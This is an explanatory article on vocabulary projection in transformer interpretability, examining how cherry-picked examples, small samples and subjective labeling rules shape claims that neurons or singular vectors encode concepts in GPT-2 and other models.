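# Cherry-picking and subjective labeling when transformer components are explained by their top vocabulary tokens

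## How a component is turned into a token list and then into a concept

Language models such as GPT-2 compute with vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that come out of training without assigned meanings. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the parts of such a model do, and vocabulary projection is one of its least demanding methods. A researcher multiplies a vector from inside the model by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words, which gives a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary. The researcher then looks for something the highest-scoring entries share and names the vector after it, for example "breakfast" or "pronouns". Anyone who repeats the multiplication will get the same scores, but the name depends on who reads the entries and on several choices that the finished paper may not show.

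### Tokens and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The model turns each input token into a vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

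After the last layer, the model multiplies the running vector by its output embedding matrix, E. The matrix has one row for each token, and the row for token w, written e_w, has as many numbers as the running vector. The score of w is the dot product of e_w and the running vector, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities without changing their ranking.

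Because the blocks only ever add, their contributions to the scores come apart cleanly. If a block adds a vector o to the stream x, the new scores are E(x + o) = Ex + Eo, and Eo is the part that comes from o. (GPT-2 also rescales the vector before multiplying it by E, a step called layer normalization, which the equation leaves out.)

### Value vectors and their scores

The feed-forward block has an inner structure that suits this arithmetic. It compares its input x with a set of fixed vectors called keys, k_1 to k_n, and turns each comparison into a single number, m_i = f(x · k_i), where f is a simple nonlinear function. Each number then scales another fixed vector, v_i, and the block adds up the results. Leaving out a constant term,

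FFN(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron: v_i is the neuron's value vector, and m_i measures how strongly the neuron fires on this input. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the keys match patterns in the text and the values hold information about which token comes next. The same weighted sum appears in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 value vectors.

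To project a value vector, multiply it by the output embedding matrix:

r_i = E v_i

The result has one score for each token in the vocabulary. The top-token list is the k tokens with the highest scores, in descending order.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) separate a neuron's effect on a token into two factors. Adding m_i v_i to the residual stream multiplies the probability of token w, before the softmax normalizes it, by exp(m_i (e_w · v_i)). The static score, e_w · v_i, depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every input. The dynamic coefficient, m_i, changes with the input but is the same for every token. The static scores therefore determine how the tokens are ranked, while the coefficient determines the strength and sign of the neuron's effect on a given input.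 A top-token list contains only static scores, so it doesn't show when the neuron fires.

In a toy model with three-number vectors and a six-token vocabulary, one neuron has the value vector v = (2, −1, 1). The row for *coffee* in E is (2, 0, 1), so the token's static score is 2×2 + (−1)×0 + 1×1 = 5.

| Token | Row e_w | Static score | Change in score if m = 0.5 | Change in score if m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
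| coffee | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| toast | (1, −1, 1) | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| morning | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| the | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| engine | (−1, 1, 0) | −3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| steel | (−2, 1, 1) | −4 | −2 | +2 |

Someone who keeps the top three tokens reads *coffee, toast, morning* and writes "breakfast". That description is fair when the coefficient is 0.5, because the neuron then makes *coffee* about twelve times as likely relative to *the*. When the coefficient is −0.5, the neuron makes *coffee* less likely by the same factor and *steel* about seven times as likely, both relative to *the*. It then promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list, which a reader who looked only there might have labeled "machinery".

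How often this matters depends on the model. Geva and colleagues' 2020 study used a network whose f turns every negative number into zero, so a coefficient could never reverse the list. GPT-2 uses a smoother function whose output can be negative, and Geva and colleagues found in 2022 that neurons with negative coefficients sometimes rank among the ten strongest contributors in a layer. Many newer models compute the coefficient as a product of two numbers, either of which can be positive or negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such neurons, describes one in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the token *again*. In a sample of about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of its activations had one sign combination with a negative coefficient, which lowers the score of *again*, so the label "again" is correct for the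 vector's direction but a poor guide to what the neuron does most of the time. The cases where *again* was a likely next word mostly had another sign combination, which made up 17.34% of activations and gave small positive coefficients.

### From the logit lens to the weights

The method began with activations, the vectors that a model produces while it processes a text. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post that introduced the "logit lens", which takes GPT-2's running vector partway through its layers and multiplies it by the output matrix as though the model had already finished. Early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later layers gave guesses closer to the final prediction. The post warned that the lens reveals "some of what is going on, not all of it". It also explained that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer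 and still compute exactly the same thing, in which case the output matrix would turn the intermediate vectors into gibberish. Such rotation is unlikely when every layer adds to the same running vector, but it is possible.

In December 2020, Geva, Schuster and colleagues extended the projection from activations to weights by applying it to value vectors. They assumed that all layers share one embedding space, but called this assumption naïve and suggested that it may fail in the lower layers. The 2022 paper used the top thirty tokens instead of only the top one, and annotators looked for concepts in them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe later extensions to the matrices inside attention heads and to the gradients that update a model in training.

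A projected activation comes with a text and an actual next word, so readers can check whether *coffee* makes sense at that point. Weights such as value vectors have no accompanying text or next word, so the move to projecting them left readers with only the token list to interpret.

Some studies label singular vectors instead of neurons. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. Researchers project whichever direction in a pair has the length of the residual stream and read its top tokens as they would for a value vector. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes this decomposition for feed-forward weights because it takes less compute than training a separate interpretive model.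 In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) point out that several recent studies had assumed, without sound justification, that the singular vectors of attention matrices reveal features, meaning properties that the model represents. They found that singular vectors do align with features in a model whose features they could observe directly, and derived conditions under which this alignment should be expected. These results support the choice of singular vectors but don't establish which concept each vector should be named after.

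### The judgments between a vector and its label

The first step is to choose which components to examine. A paper can print a dozen token lists, but even the smallest GPT-2 has tens of thousands of value vectors. Cherry-picking means showing components because their lists are striking, without saying how they were chosen or how typical they are. The selection can mislead readers even if every printed list is accurate.

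Every vector gives two token lists, one for each sign. For a value vector, the sign of its coefficient determines which list the neuron promotes. For a singular vector, which list the software puts on top is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged.

Then someone has to decide how to prepare the vector and where to cut the list. Thirty tokens are about 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary. In the toy example, a cut after two tokens leaves *coffee, toast*, which could equally be labeled "café orders", and a cut after four adds *the*, which the reader must explain away. Applying layer normalization also changes the list somewhat. Geva and colleagues compared the top thirty tokens of GPT-2's value vectors with and without it and found an average overlap of 64.5%, counting shared tokens as a fraction of all tokens in either list. This means that about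 six or seven of the thirty tokens change. They concluded that the concepts stay the same, which is plausible for a list with a strong theme but less so for one with barely four related words.

Real lists also contain word fragments and near-duplicates. The top ten tokens for one GPT-2 value vector in the 2022 paper are *respectful, honorable, healthy, decent, fair, erning, neutral, peacefully, respected, reconc*. A reader will probably drop *erning* as a meaningless fragment and silently complete *reconc* to "reconcile". Both choices are reasonable, and both make the list look more coherent. Another vector's top ten has eight spellings of "thank" and "thanks", which differ in capitals or in special characters that the printed list omits. It is unclear whether these count as eight pieces of evidence or one.

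Naming the concept leaves the most room for subjective judgment. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposes the output embedding matrix of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The singular vectors on the vocabulary side already hold one number per token, so the top tokens can be read off without further projection. For one vector, Miyashita picks out *auditor, Auditor, evangel, imperson, Avatar, vamp* and *sabot*, and suggests that they share a direction for "authority, legitimacy, and their subversion". Another reader could notice that *evangel*, *imperson* and *sabot* are the beginnings of "evangelist", "impersonator" and "saboteur", group them with "auditor" and "vampire", and name the direction "stems of nouns for kinds of person". Miyashita's reading implies that words like "legitimate" or "forged" should also score well, whereas the alternative implies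 that the beginnings of "journalist" and "pianist" should. The seven tokens alone don't show which name is right. They may also have no common meaning, though people asked to find one often will. This habit of seeing a meaningful pattern in unrelated items is called apophenia, and it is a risk here because annotators find some concepts even in lists made from random vectors.

A component's name can easily grow into a post-hoc narrative, an account of what the component does that someone composes after seeing its tokens and fits to them. "Subversion" may be a small example, since "authority" covers the auditor and the extra word covers the impersonator and the saboteur. Elsewhere in the same paper, Miyashita notes that the singular values of Google's Gemma model fall in steps, and speculates from this that Google may have built controllability into its training. Miyashita labels the idea unverified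 and without empirical support. Without that label, readers could easily mistake it for a result.

Last, the author decides which tokens to print. The 2022 paper's table of example vectors lists four to nine tokens per vector, although the annotators worked from thirty. Short lists are easier to read, but they leave out most of the tokens that could count against the name.

Guides to the field describe this practice. Rai and colleagues, writing for newcomers, report that human evaluators typically do the interpreting, and give the example of pancakes, coffee and bread pointing to a "breakfast" feature. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide based on a survey of more than 200 papers, still teaches the same procedure of projecting the vector and inspecting the most probable tokens to "directly interpret the semantic content" it encodes. Its examples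 are a neuron that boosts *press, news* and *media*, and a "food" feature whose top tokens include *Food* and *food*. Any two readers would agree on these easy cases, but a student who learned from them would be poorly prepared for a list like *auditor, vamp, sabot*. The survey rates the evidence from vocabulary projection as correlational. It recommends lightweight methods of this kind for generating hypotheses and for screening, followed by causal experiments before anyone makes a firm claim about mechanism.

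## Choosing which components to show

Geva and colleagues' 2022 paper lists the top tokens of three value vectors from GPT-2. One list includes *drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi*, and another includes *which, whose, Which, whom, where, who, wherein*. Few readers would object to labeling these "food and drink" and "words that introduce relative clauses". But readers can't infer much about the rest of the model's 36,864 value vectors from these three without knowing how Geva and colleagues chose them.

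### What an example can support

A clean token list is one whose tokens mostly fit a single concept. Researchers can offer such a list as evidence that at least one component has a clean list, that most do, or that a particular one does, but each claim needs a different sample.

One example is enough to show that some component has a clean list, even if the researcher read ten thousand lists to find it.

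To show that most components have clean lists of top tokens, a researcher needs to draw a random sample from all the components the claim covers and count both the clean and the messy lists.

A claim about a particular component usually concerns one that already matters for another reason, such as an attention head that helps the model recall facts. Only that head's own top tokens are relevant to the claim, and the researcher has to choose the head before reading them. If the researcher chose the head because its top tokens fit one concept, they are much weaker evidence that the head handles that concept, because a search through enough heads would have turned up such a list somewhere.

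A hand-picked example therefore supports only the claim that some component has a clean list.

### What a search turns up by chance

Suppose, for illustration, that chance alone produces a striking list of top tokens once in a thousand tries. About 37 of GPT-2's 36,864 value vectors would then have striking lists by accident, enough to fill several pages of examples. Reading both ends of each ranking would double the number of such lists to about 74. Even at a rate of one in ten thousand, a full search of one end would probably find three or four, and the chance of finding at least one would be about 97%. Larger models would produce more of these lists. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so at one in a thousand, about 14 neurons per layer would have striking lists by accident.

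The same arithmetic shows why it helps to choose a component before looking at its tokens. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses singular vectors to study individual attention heads, and its main candidates are two heads in GPT-2 and three in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. Earlier studies had linked these heads to the models' factual answers. The matrix that determines what a GPT-2 head writes has 64 singular vectors, which give 128 token lists because each vector has two ends. If each list has a one in a thousand chance of looking striking by accident, the probability that at least one of the 128 does is about 12%, so a striking list is fair evidence about a head chosen in advance. Someone who searched all 144 heads in the model would expect to find about 18 such lists by accident, so a striking list is poor evidence about a head chosen because of it.

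Researchers can also choose which lists to read based on each component's effect on the model's output. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* introduces a measure of how much each singular direction in a feed-forward layer contributes to a prediction. A researcher could rank directions by this measure and print the token lists for the top ten, whatever they looked like.

### What a random sample can show

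A small random sample can be informative, but it leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose a researcher draws 20 lists at random and finds none of them interpretable. If the true share of interpretable lists is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The researcher can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 14%. That is enough to reject the claim that most lists are interpretable, but not to show that none are, since 14% of GPT-2's value vectors is more than 5,000.

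With 120 lists, of which half are interpretable, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.09

The true share would then probably lie between 41% and 59%, so even this sample couldn't settle whether most lists are interpretable.

Geva and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each of GPT-2's 12 layers, 120 in all, and another 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Nearly every token printed in their table of examples fits its concept, whereas annotators could assign only 37% of the tokens in the random GPT-2 lists to any concept. The paper gives no rule for choosing the table's vectors, so the table shows that clean lists exist, but the random sample is the evidence about the model as a whole. Readers who remember only the table will overestimate how often the model's top tokens fit a concept.

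The random draw has limits too. The 37% is a share of tokens, not of vectors. It could mean that about a third of the vectors have perfect lists and the rest have no related tokens, or that every vector has eleven related tokens among its thirty. The results for single layers, which range from about 20% to 65% in GPT-2, are also less certain than they look because each depends on ten vectors. If five of the ten were interpretable, the true share in that layer could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Having thirty tokens per vector narrows this range less than it would if the tokens were independent, because tokens in the same list tend to fit a concept together or not at all.

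### The charge of cherry-picking

In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, Beren Millidge and Sid Black argued that singular vectors are better units to read than neurons. In support, they wrote that anyone who plays with the code from an earlier paper can quickly see that its "headline results are quite cherrypicked", because most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026) still cites the post.

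Millidge and Black identify the paper they complain about only through a link. They credit it with the idea that many of a model's weight matrices can be projected onto the vocabulary because they match the residual stream in size. The paper is most likely *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* by Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022). *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* has this idea as its thesis, and it extended the projection from value vectors to all the weights of a transformer.

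Dar and colleagues disclosed that they selected their examples. They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads across 24 layers, and wrote that they "manually choose a few heads" to present. For the feed-forward layers, they showed random pairs of a key and its value vector, drawn only from the roughly 5% of pairs whose top-100 lists overlapped by at least 15%. These examples illustrate that keys and values often share a topic, but the filter had already removed most of the pairs that don't.

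They found another group of examples by searching for a topic. They averaged the embeddings of a few words, such as *cm*, *kg* and *inches*, ranked all the value vectors by how well they matched the average, and showed some of the results. This is a sensible way to find a vector that promotes units of measurement, but it can't show that such vectors are common, because any vector that ranks high in the search will tend to have measurement words near the top of its list.

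The charge of cherry-picking is fair if it means that the printed lists are much cleaner than a typical neuron's. It doesn't show that Dar and colleagues hid their selection, and it doesn't affect their other experiments. In one, they compared the weight vectors that a text activates with the model's running vector for the same text, using a randomly chosen running vector as a control. In another, they matched the layers of two separately trained copies of the model BERT. Neither result depends on anyone finding a token list striking. The charge also doesn't apply to the random draw by Geva and colleagues, although that draw lends it some support, since annotators could place only a minority of the tokens. Millidge and Black give no count for neurons, and they base their statement that most neurons lack a clear theme on their impression from using the code.

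### How Millidge and Black chose their own examples

Millidge and Black wrote that their results came "without cherrypicking", and that roughly 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks were highly interpretable. (A block here is one layer of the model, with its attention and feed-forward parts.)

However, they present only five of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads (heads 10, 15, 8, 3 and 2 of block 22) and don't explain why they picked these. All five come from the range of blocks that they say is the most interpretable, around 15 to 22. But they included head 2 because many of its lists made no sense to them, and they published a notebook that lets readers inspect any other head.

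Their evidence on feed-forward layers is better. They labeled the leading 40 singular vectors of the input weights in all 24 blocks, 960 in total, which took about six hours. Nobody chose these vectors for their tokens, since the decomposition fixes their order before anyone reads a list. They also had the language model GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors per block in three sizes of GPT-2. Whatever one thinks of the labels, a sweep like this answers the charge of cherry-picking in a way that a few tables of examples can't. (The headline figure does go a little beyond the sweeps, which stopped at 40 and 30 vectors, not 50.)

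The headline rate covers only the top 50 of the 1,024 singular vectors in each of these matrices, or about 5%. Millidge and Black report that vectors beyond about the hundredth tend to be uninterpretable. If so, even if all of the first hundred were interpretable, only about a tenth of the singular vectors in a block would be. The rate also covers only later blocks, and Millidge and Black found most of the vectors in roughly the first five blocks uninterpretable.

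Millidge and Black make an uneven comparison between the top few percent of singular vectors and neurons in general. Focusing on the leading vectors makes sense because the matrix acts most strongly in those directions, but a fairer test would sample both groups at random, or also rank the neurons by some measure of importance and keep only the top few percent.

### The case for picked examples

Choosing striking examples is a normal part of discovery. Someone has to notice that a neuron's top tokens are all about food before anyone can ask how many neurons are like it. If a kind of component makes up 1% of the model, a random sample of 20 components would miss it about four times out of five.

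Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend this kind of work more generally. They argue that young sciences need qualitative observation because researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to test. They trust an observation when it shows what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object itself rather than from noise or the measurement. Their example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under the microscope. They write that Hooke's drawing would be just as convincing if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and left them out.

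Some token lists meet this standard, at least for noise. One list in Millidge and Black's post reads *Pupp, Dog, dog, kitten, puppy, dogs, Dog, Veter, puppies, kittens, veterinarian, cat, Dogs, Cat, Vet*. Suppose that 200 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, or 0.4%, have to do with pets, and that these fifteen tokens count as only four independent draws because they are closely related. The probability that all four draws are pet tokens is then about 2.6 in ten billion. A search through 36,864 lists for any of a thousand equally narrow themes would succeed by accident less than 1% of the time. The inputs are guesses, but the result suggests that selection alone is a poor explanation for a list this uniform. Selection is a much better explanation for *auditor, evangel, vamp, sabot*, where the reader made up the theme after seeing the tokens.

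The standard requires ruling out noise and also showing that the structure comes from the component being explained. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, images meant to show which parts of a picture matter to a network. Some of these maps look richly structured mainly because they reproduce the original picture. Token lists have a similar weakness. The rows of the output embedding matrix for *dog*, *Dog* and *dogs* will usually be similar, so a vector that gives one of them a high score will tend to do the same for the others. Part of the structure in the list then comes from the vocabulary rather than from the neuron.

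Olah and Jermyn are also wary of replacing examples with a percentage, because a number can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. In their own work on splitting a model's activations into features, summary statistics made one technique look promising, and they realized they had been misled only when they inspected the features. A rate such as "70–80% interpretable" combines hundreds of subjective decisions, so readers still need to see some of the token lists behind it.

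This is a strong defense of picked examples as a source of hypotheses and as proof that a phenomenon exists. It does not support generalizing from a few good examples to most components, and Olah and Jermyn themselves warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

### Less visible selection

Even a researcher who draws components at random makes other choices that affect how clean the lists look.

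The choice of layer can change a result considerably. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) present ROTATE, a method that searches for directions that are related to a neuron's weight vector and whose scores are concentrated on a few tokens. They call these directions vocabulary channels. For their main experiments, they sampled 100 random neurons per layer but chose two layers per model because those layers align well with the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, 71% of the channels in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22 passed a test of whether the channel's description predicts what activates the neuron. An appendix adds layers 4 and 8, where about half passed, so readers can see how much the choice of layers contributed.

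One figure in the same paper gives a more favorable impression than the measured pass rate. It shows test results for four channels of a single neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, and all four pass, whereas 47% passed in the random sample from that layer. Avrahamy and colleagues state that the figure contains only passing channels, so an attentive reader won't be misled, but someone who skims the figures will see only passes. Their table of example channels also shows "selected" channels for two neurons, with up to five tokens each and gaps in the numbering, without a stated rule for the selection.

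Sign is another hidden choice. A researcher who reads the tokens at both ends of a vector's scores and prints the better list has two chances of finding a theme. Miyashita's code avoids this by always taking the highest-scoring end, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so half of the lists go unread for no particular reason. Avrahamy and colleagues decide which end of a channel carries its meaning by using the skewness of the scores, which measures whether the extreme values lie mostly at the top or at the bottom. This rule also picks one end, without anyone reading the tokens.

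Millidge and Black's results show that stopping at the top 50 singular vectors would give a very different rate from stopping at the top 500. Vectors of neighboring rank can also be hard to separate. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors within the shared plane is equally valid. If the values are close, a small change in the weights can mix the vectors and change both token lists. In Miyashita's analysis of GPT-OSS-120B, vectors 13 and 14 have singular values of 5.42 and 5.40, so a slightly different training run might have blended them. The list for 13 contains Spanish field names from computer code, such as *.usuario* and *.estado*, and the list for 14 begins *taus, centres, gels, knots*.

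Finally, authors choose which tokens to mention. Miyashita examined 30 singular vectors of GPT-OSS-120B and described eight of them in the main text. An appendix lists the leading tokens of the first 20, so readers can check most of the descriptions. The main text describes vector 2 as "attribute and category nouns" and cites *Colours, Ages, Batteries, Bench* and *Arms*. Its top fifteen tokens in the appendix also include *Dressing, Spill, Frequ, Favor, Perman, Cutting, Stabil* and *Cooling*. The clearest property all fifteen share is that they start with a capital letter. The vector scores 0.10 on Miyashita's own measure of how closely a list's tokens cluster, below the model's average of 0.14.

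The appendix also includes vectors that the main text leaves out, such as vector 12, whose top tokens include *bunny*, *.bump*, *.@*, *.fly*, *wink* and *hoodie*. It stops before vector 26, which Miyashita linked to authority and its subversion, so readers can't see which tokens appeared alongside *auditor* and *sabot*. Miyashita printed no lists for a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, because some contained offensive vocabulary, but offered them to researchers on request.

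Discarding tokens is less of a problem when the rule is set before anyone reads the lists. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in training and whose embeddings have extreme lengths, because their method would otherwise keep returning to them. The exclusions come from a published list, so they can't favor one concept over another the way dropping awkward fragments by eye can.

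Optimization can take selection further by producing clean lists instead of picking them from an existing set. ROTATE adjusts a direction until its scores are concentrated on a few tokens, which makes a clean list likely. In a check on 20 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues found that 97.1% of the channels' top tokens lay outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection. Their median rank there was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. The authors take this as a sign that the method finds content that ordinary projection misses. It also means that a channel's clean list is weak evidence about the neuron until other tests connect the two. The authors ran such tests by removing channels and measuring how the neuron's activation changed.

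## Setting a rule for when a token list counts as a concept

Even with a fair sample of components, a researcher has to decide which lists count as successes. Suppose a list of thirty tokens contains five kinds of fish and twenty-five words with nothing obvious in common. A researcher who looks for any repeated theme will record the concept "fish", while one who expects most of the list to fit will record a failure. Both decisions are defensible, but over a few hundred lists they can produce very different success rates for the same model.

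### The 2022 annotation study

Geva and colleagues (2022) gave a written rule to their annotators, who were graduate students in natural language processing. The students read the top thirty tokens of each of the 280 value vectors in the random sample and looked for patterns, which counted only if at least four tokens shared them. They numbered each pattern and wrote its number beside every token that fitted. They also classed each pattern as semantic, such as animals or names of Indian actors, or syntactic, such as plurals or words starting with "dis-". For WikiLM, the researchers added a class for names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary.

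The paper lists a description of each pattern as one of the steps, but the instructions made the description optional. Four tokens could therefore count as a concept even if nobody described the concept.

WikiLM's vocabulary consists of whole words, many of them rare, so the researchers attached short definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database, or from Wikipedia when WordNet had none. The students could also search the web. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average, or about 40 hours for all 280.

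The students assigned 55.1% of the tokens in WikiLM's lists and 36.7% of those in GPT-2's to a concept, or about 16.5 and 11 tokens per list. They found an average of 1.5 concepts per vector in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2. That works out to 10 or 11 tokens per concept in both models, so a typical concept covered about a third of its list. Geva and colleagues concluded that value vectors encode small sets of well-defined concepts. The counts show that the sets are small, but whether the concepts are well-defined depends on how broadly the students drew each one.

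### Where the threshold of four came from

The rule has a precedent in the 2020 study of keys, the vectors that determine when a neuron fires. Geva and colleagues showed experts the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most strongly. A pattern had to occur in at least three of the 25, which the researchers considered unlikely for random sentences. Each key was labeled by one expert, and the experts found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern.

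The 2022 threshold is proportionally almost the same, 4 of 30 instead of 3 of 25, but the paper doesn't repeat the argument about chance. How well that argument carries over depends on how broad the pattern is. If a fraction p of the vocabulary fits a pattern, and the thirty tokens are independent random draws, the probability that at least four of them fit is

P = 1 − Σ C(30, j) p^j (1 − p)^(30−j), summing over j = 0, 1, 2, 3

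For a pattern that fits 1% of the vocabulary, the chance is about 1 in 4,500. For one that fits 10%, as plural nouns might, it is about 35%. Four tokens are therefore good evidence for "mammals" and almost none for "plurals", yet the rule is the same for both. Names are also a broad class in WikiLM, and they were the only concepts the students found in its lists from random vectors.

Narrow patterns can also turn up by chance if a reader considers enough of them. A reader who can recognize a thousand patterns, each fitting 1% of the vocabulary, would find one in roughly every four or five random lists.

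### Three readings of one list

Geva and colleagues print one complete annotation, for value vector 1090 in layer 6 of WikiLM. The student annotator found two concepts, "positions/directions" and "naming", and left three words unlabeled. The table below groups the thirty words and compares the student's labels with two alternatives.

| Words | Student's labels | Ahead and behind | Four themes |
|---|---|---|---|
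| front, ahead, forward, fore, lead, leading | positions/directions | ahead or earlier | place and direction |
| before, Before, preceded, preceding, prior, Past, Pre | positions/directions | ahead or earlier | time and order |
| anterior | positions/directions | ahead or earlier | animal bodies |
| rear, aft, backwards | positions/directions | behind | place and direction |
| posterior | positions/directions | behind | animal bodies |
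| hind | none | behind | animal bodies |
| north, northbound, east, upstream | positions/directions | none | place and direction |
| upperparts | positions/directions | none | animal bodies |
| chin | none | none | animal bodies |
| Then | positions/directions | none | time and order |
| name, Name, surname | naming | none | words and names |
| Etymology | none | none | words and names |
| **Tokens covered** | **27 of 30 (90%)** | **19 of 30 (63%)** | **30 of 30 (100%)** |

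The student's main label fits 24 words, but only because it is broad. It covers *Then* and *Past*, which describe time, and opposites such as *front* and *rear*.

The "ahead and behind" reading is narrower and more informative. It suggests that the vector mainly promotes words for what lies in front or comes earlier, and a smaller group of words for what lies behind. A strict reader would leave out the compass words *north*, *northbound* and *east*, because three words is one short of the threshold.

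The four-theme reading draws on WikiLM's training data, Wikipedia articles, in which words like *upperparts*, *chin* and *hind* appear in descriptions of birds and other animals. This reading groups these words as a separate theme, which gives *chin* a theme, and puts *Etymology* with the naming words, which brings that group up to four. Every word then belongs to a concept, and the vector has four concepts instead of two. Both alternatives satisfy the four-token rule.

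The student's own labels do not quite follow the rule, because "naming" covers only *name*, *Name* and *surname*. Removing that label lowers the list's coverage from 90% to 80% and its number of concepts from two to one. Similar mistakes elsewhere would have inflated the average number of concepts more than the average coverage.

The attached definitions may also have affected the result. *Hind* belongs with *rear* and *posterior*, as in "hind legs", but its definition described a spotted fish, and the student left it blank. The definition for *posterior* described the buttocks, the one for *prior* the head of a religious order, and the one for *leading* a strip of metal used in printing, but the student still counted all three words as positions.

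### Whether stopwords count

A rule also has to specify which kinds of pattern qualify. The result of one of the 2022 study's comparisons depends on whether stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") count as a concept.

Geva and colleagues wanted to show that single value vectors are easier to interpret than a feed-forward layer's whole update to the residual stream, so they also looked for concepts in the top tokens of ten random updates per layer.

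| Share of tokens with a concept | GPT-2, stopwords included | GPT-2, stopwords excluded | WikiLM, stopwords included | WikiLM, stopwords excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 37% | 36.7% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Whole-layer updates | 46% | 11.8% | 39.4% | 19.7% |

In GPT-2, whole-layer updates score higher than single vectors if stopwords and punctuation count as a concept, and much lower if they don't. The two would tie if a labeler accepted about 73% of the stopword tokens. In WikiLM, single vectors score higher either way, so the paper's case for splitting up the update doesn't depend entirely on excluding stopwords and punctuation.

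Excluding stopwords is reasonable because they are likely in almost any text, so a list of them reveals little about what a layer contributes to a particular prediction. But a language model also has to predict words like "the". Geva and colleagues found groups of value vectors, spread over all the layers, that promote common tokens, and suggested that these vectors may handle easy predictions. A rule that excludes stopwords treats such vectors as uninterpretable even though their function is fairly clear.

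Stopwords are also hard to separate from syntactic concepts. The paper's table of examples includes a vector for *she, her, they, their* and another for *which, whose, whom, who*. Both look like reasonable syntactic concepts, but standard stopword lists contain most of these words.

Millidge and Black faced the same choice when they labeled the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium. The leading vector in a matrix often had a list of very common words, and when labeling by hand, they generally treated these lists as uninterpretable. But they also used GPT-3 to label vectors automatically, and their prompt gave a list of common words and punctuation as an example of a shared concept. This may partly explain why the leading vectors scored poorly in the manual results but not in the automated ones.

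### A stricter rule

When labeling vectors by hand, Millidge and Black required roughly 70–80% of a vector's tokens to fit one semantic theme, a threshold they called subjective. They rejected polysemantic lists (those with more than one theme) and tended to reject lists whose theme was very broad or surrounded by many unrelated tokens. They spent an average of 22.5 seconds on each vector, while Geva and colleagues' students spent about 23 times as long. Faster labeling leaves less time to invent a theme but also less time to look up unfamiliar words.

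In a list of thirty tokens, 70–80% is 21 to 24 tokens, whereas the 2022 study required only four, or 13%. A list of ten legal terms, ten fish and ten colors would have 100% coverage and three concepts under the 2022 rule, but Millidge and Black would reject it because it has several themes. They would also reject a list of four fish and 26 unrelated words, which would have one concept under the 2022 rule.

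The WikiLM list about positions would pass the stricter rule under the student's label, which fits exactly 80% of the tokens. It would fail under either alternative, because the largest theme covers less than half of the list. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the subjective judgment, because a labeler can often meet a higher one by choosing a broader label.

The 37% coverage for GPT-2's value vectors and Millidge and Black's headline rate of 70–80% don't show that singular vectors are about twice as interpretable as neurons, because 37% is a share of tokens and 70–80% is a share of vectors. If 36.7% of all tokens belong to a concept, the share of vectors with at least 70% of their tokens in a single concept could be anywhere from zero to about 52%, since 0.52 × 0.70 ≈ 0.367.

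The two studies also labeled different kinds of vector in different sizes of GPT-2. A fair comparison would have the same people apply one rule to both kinds of vector in the same model.

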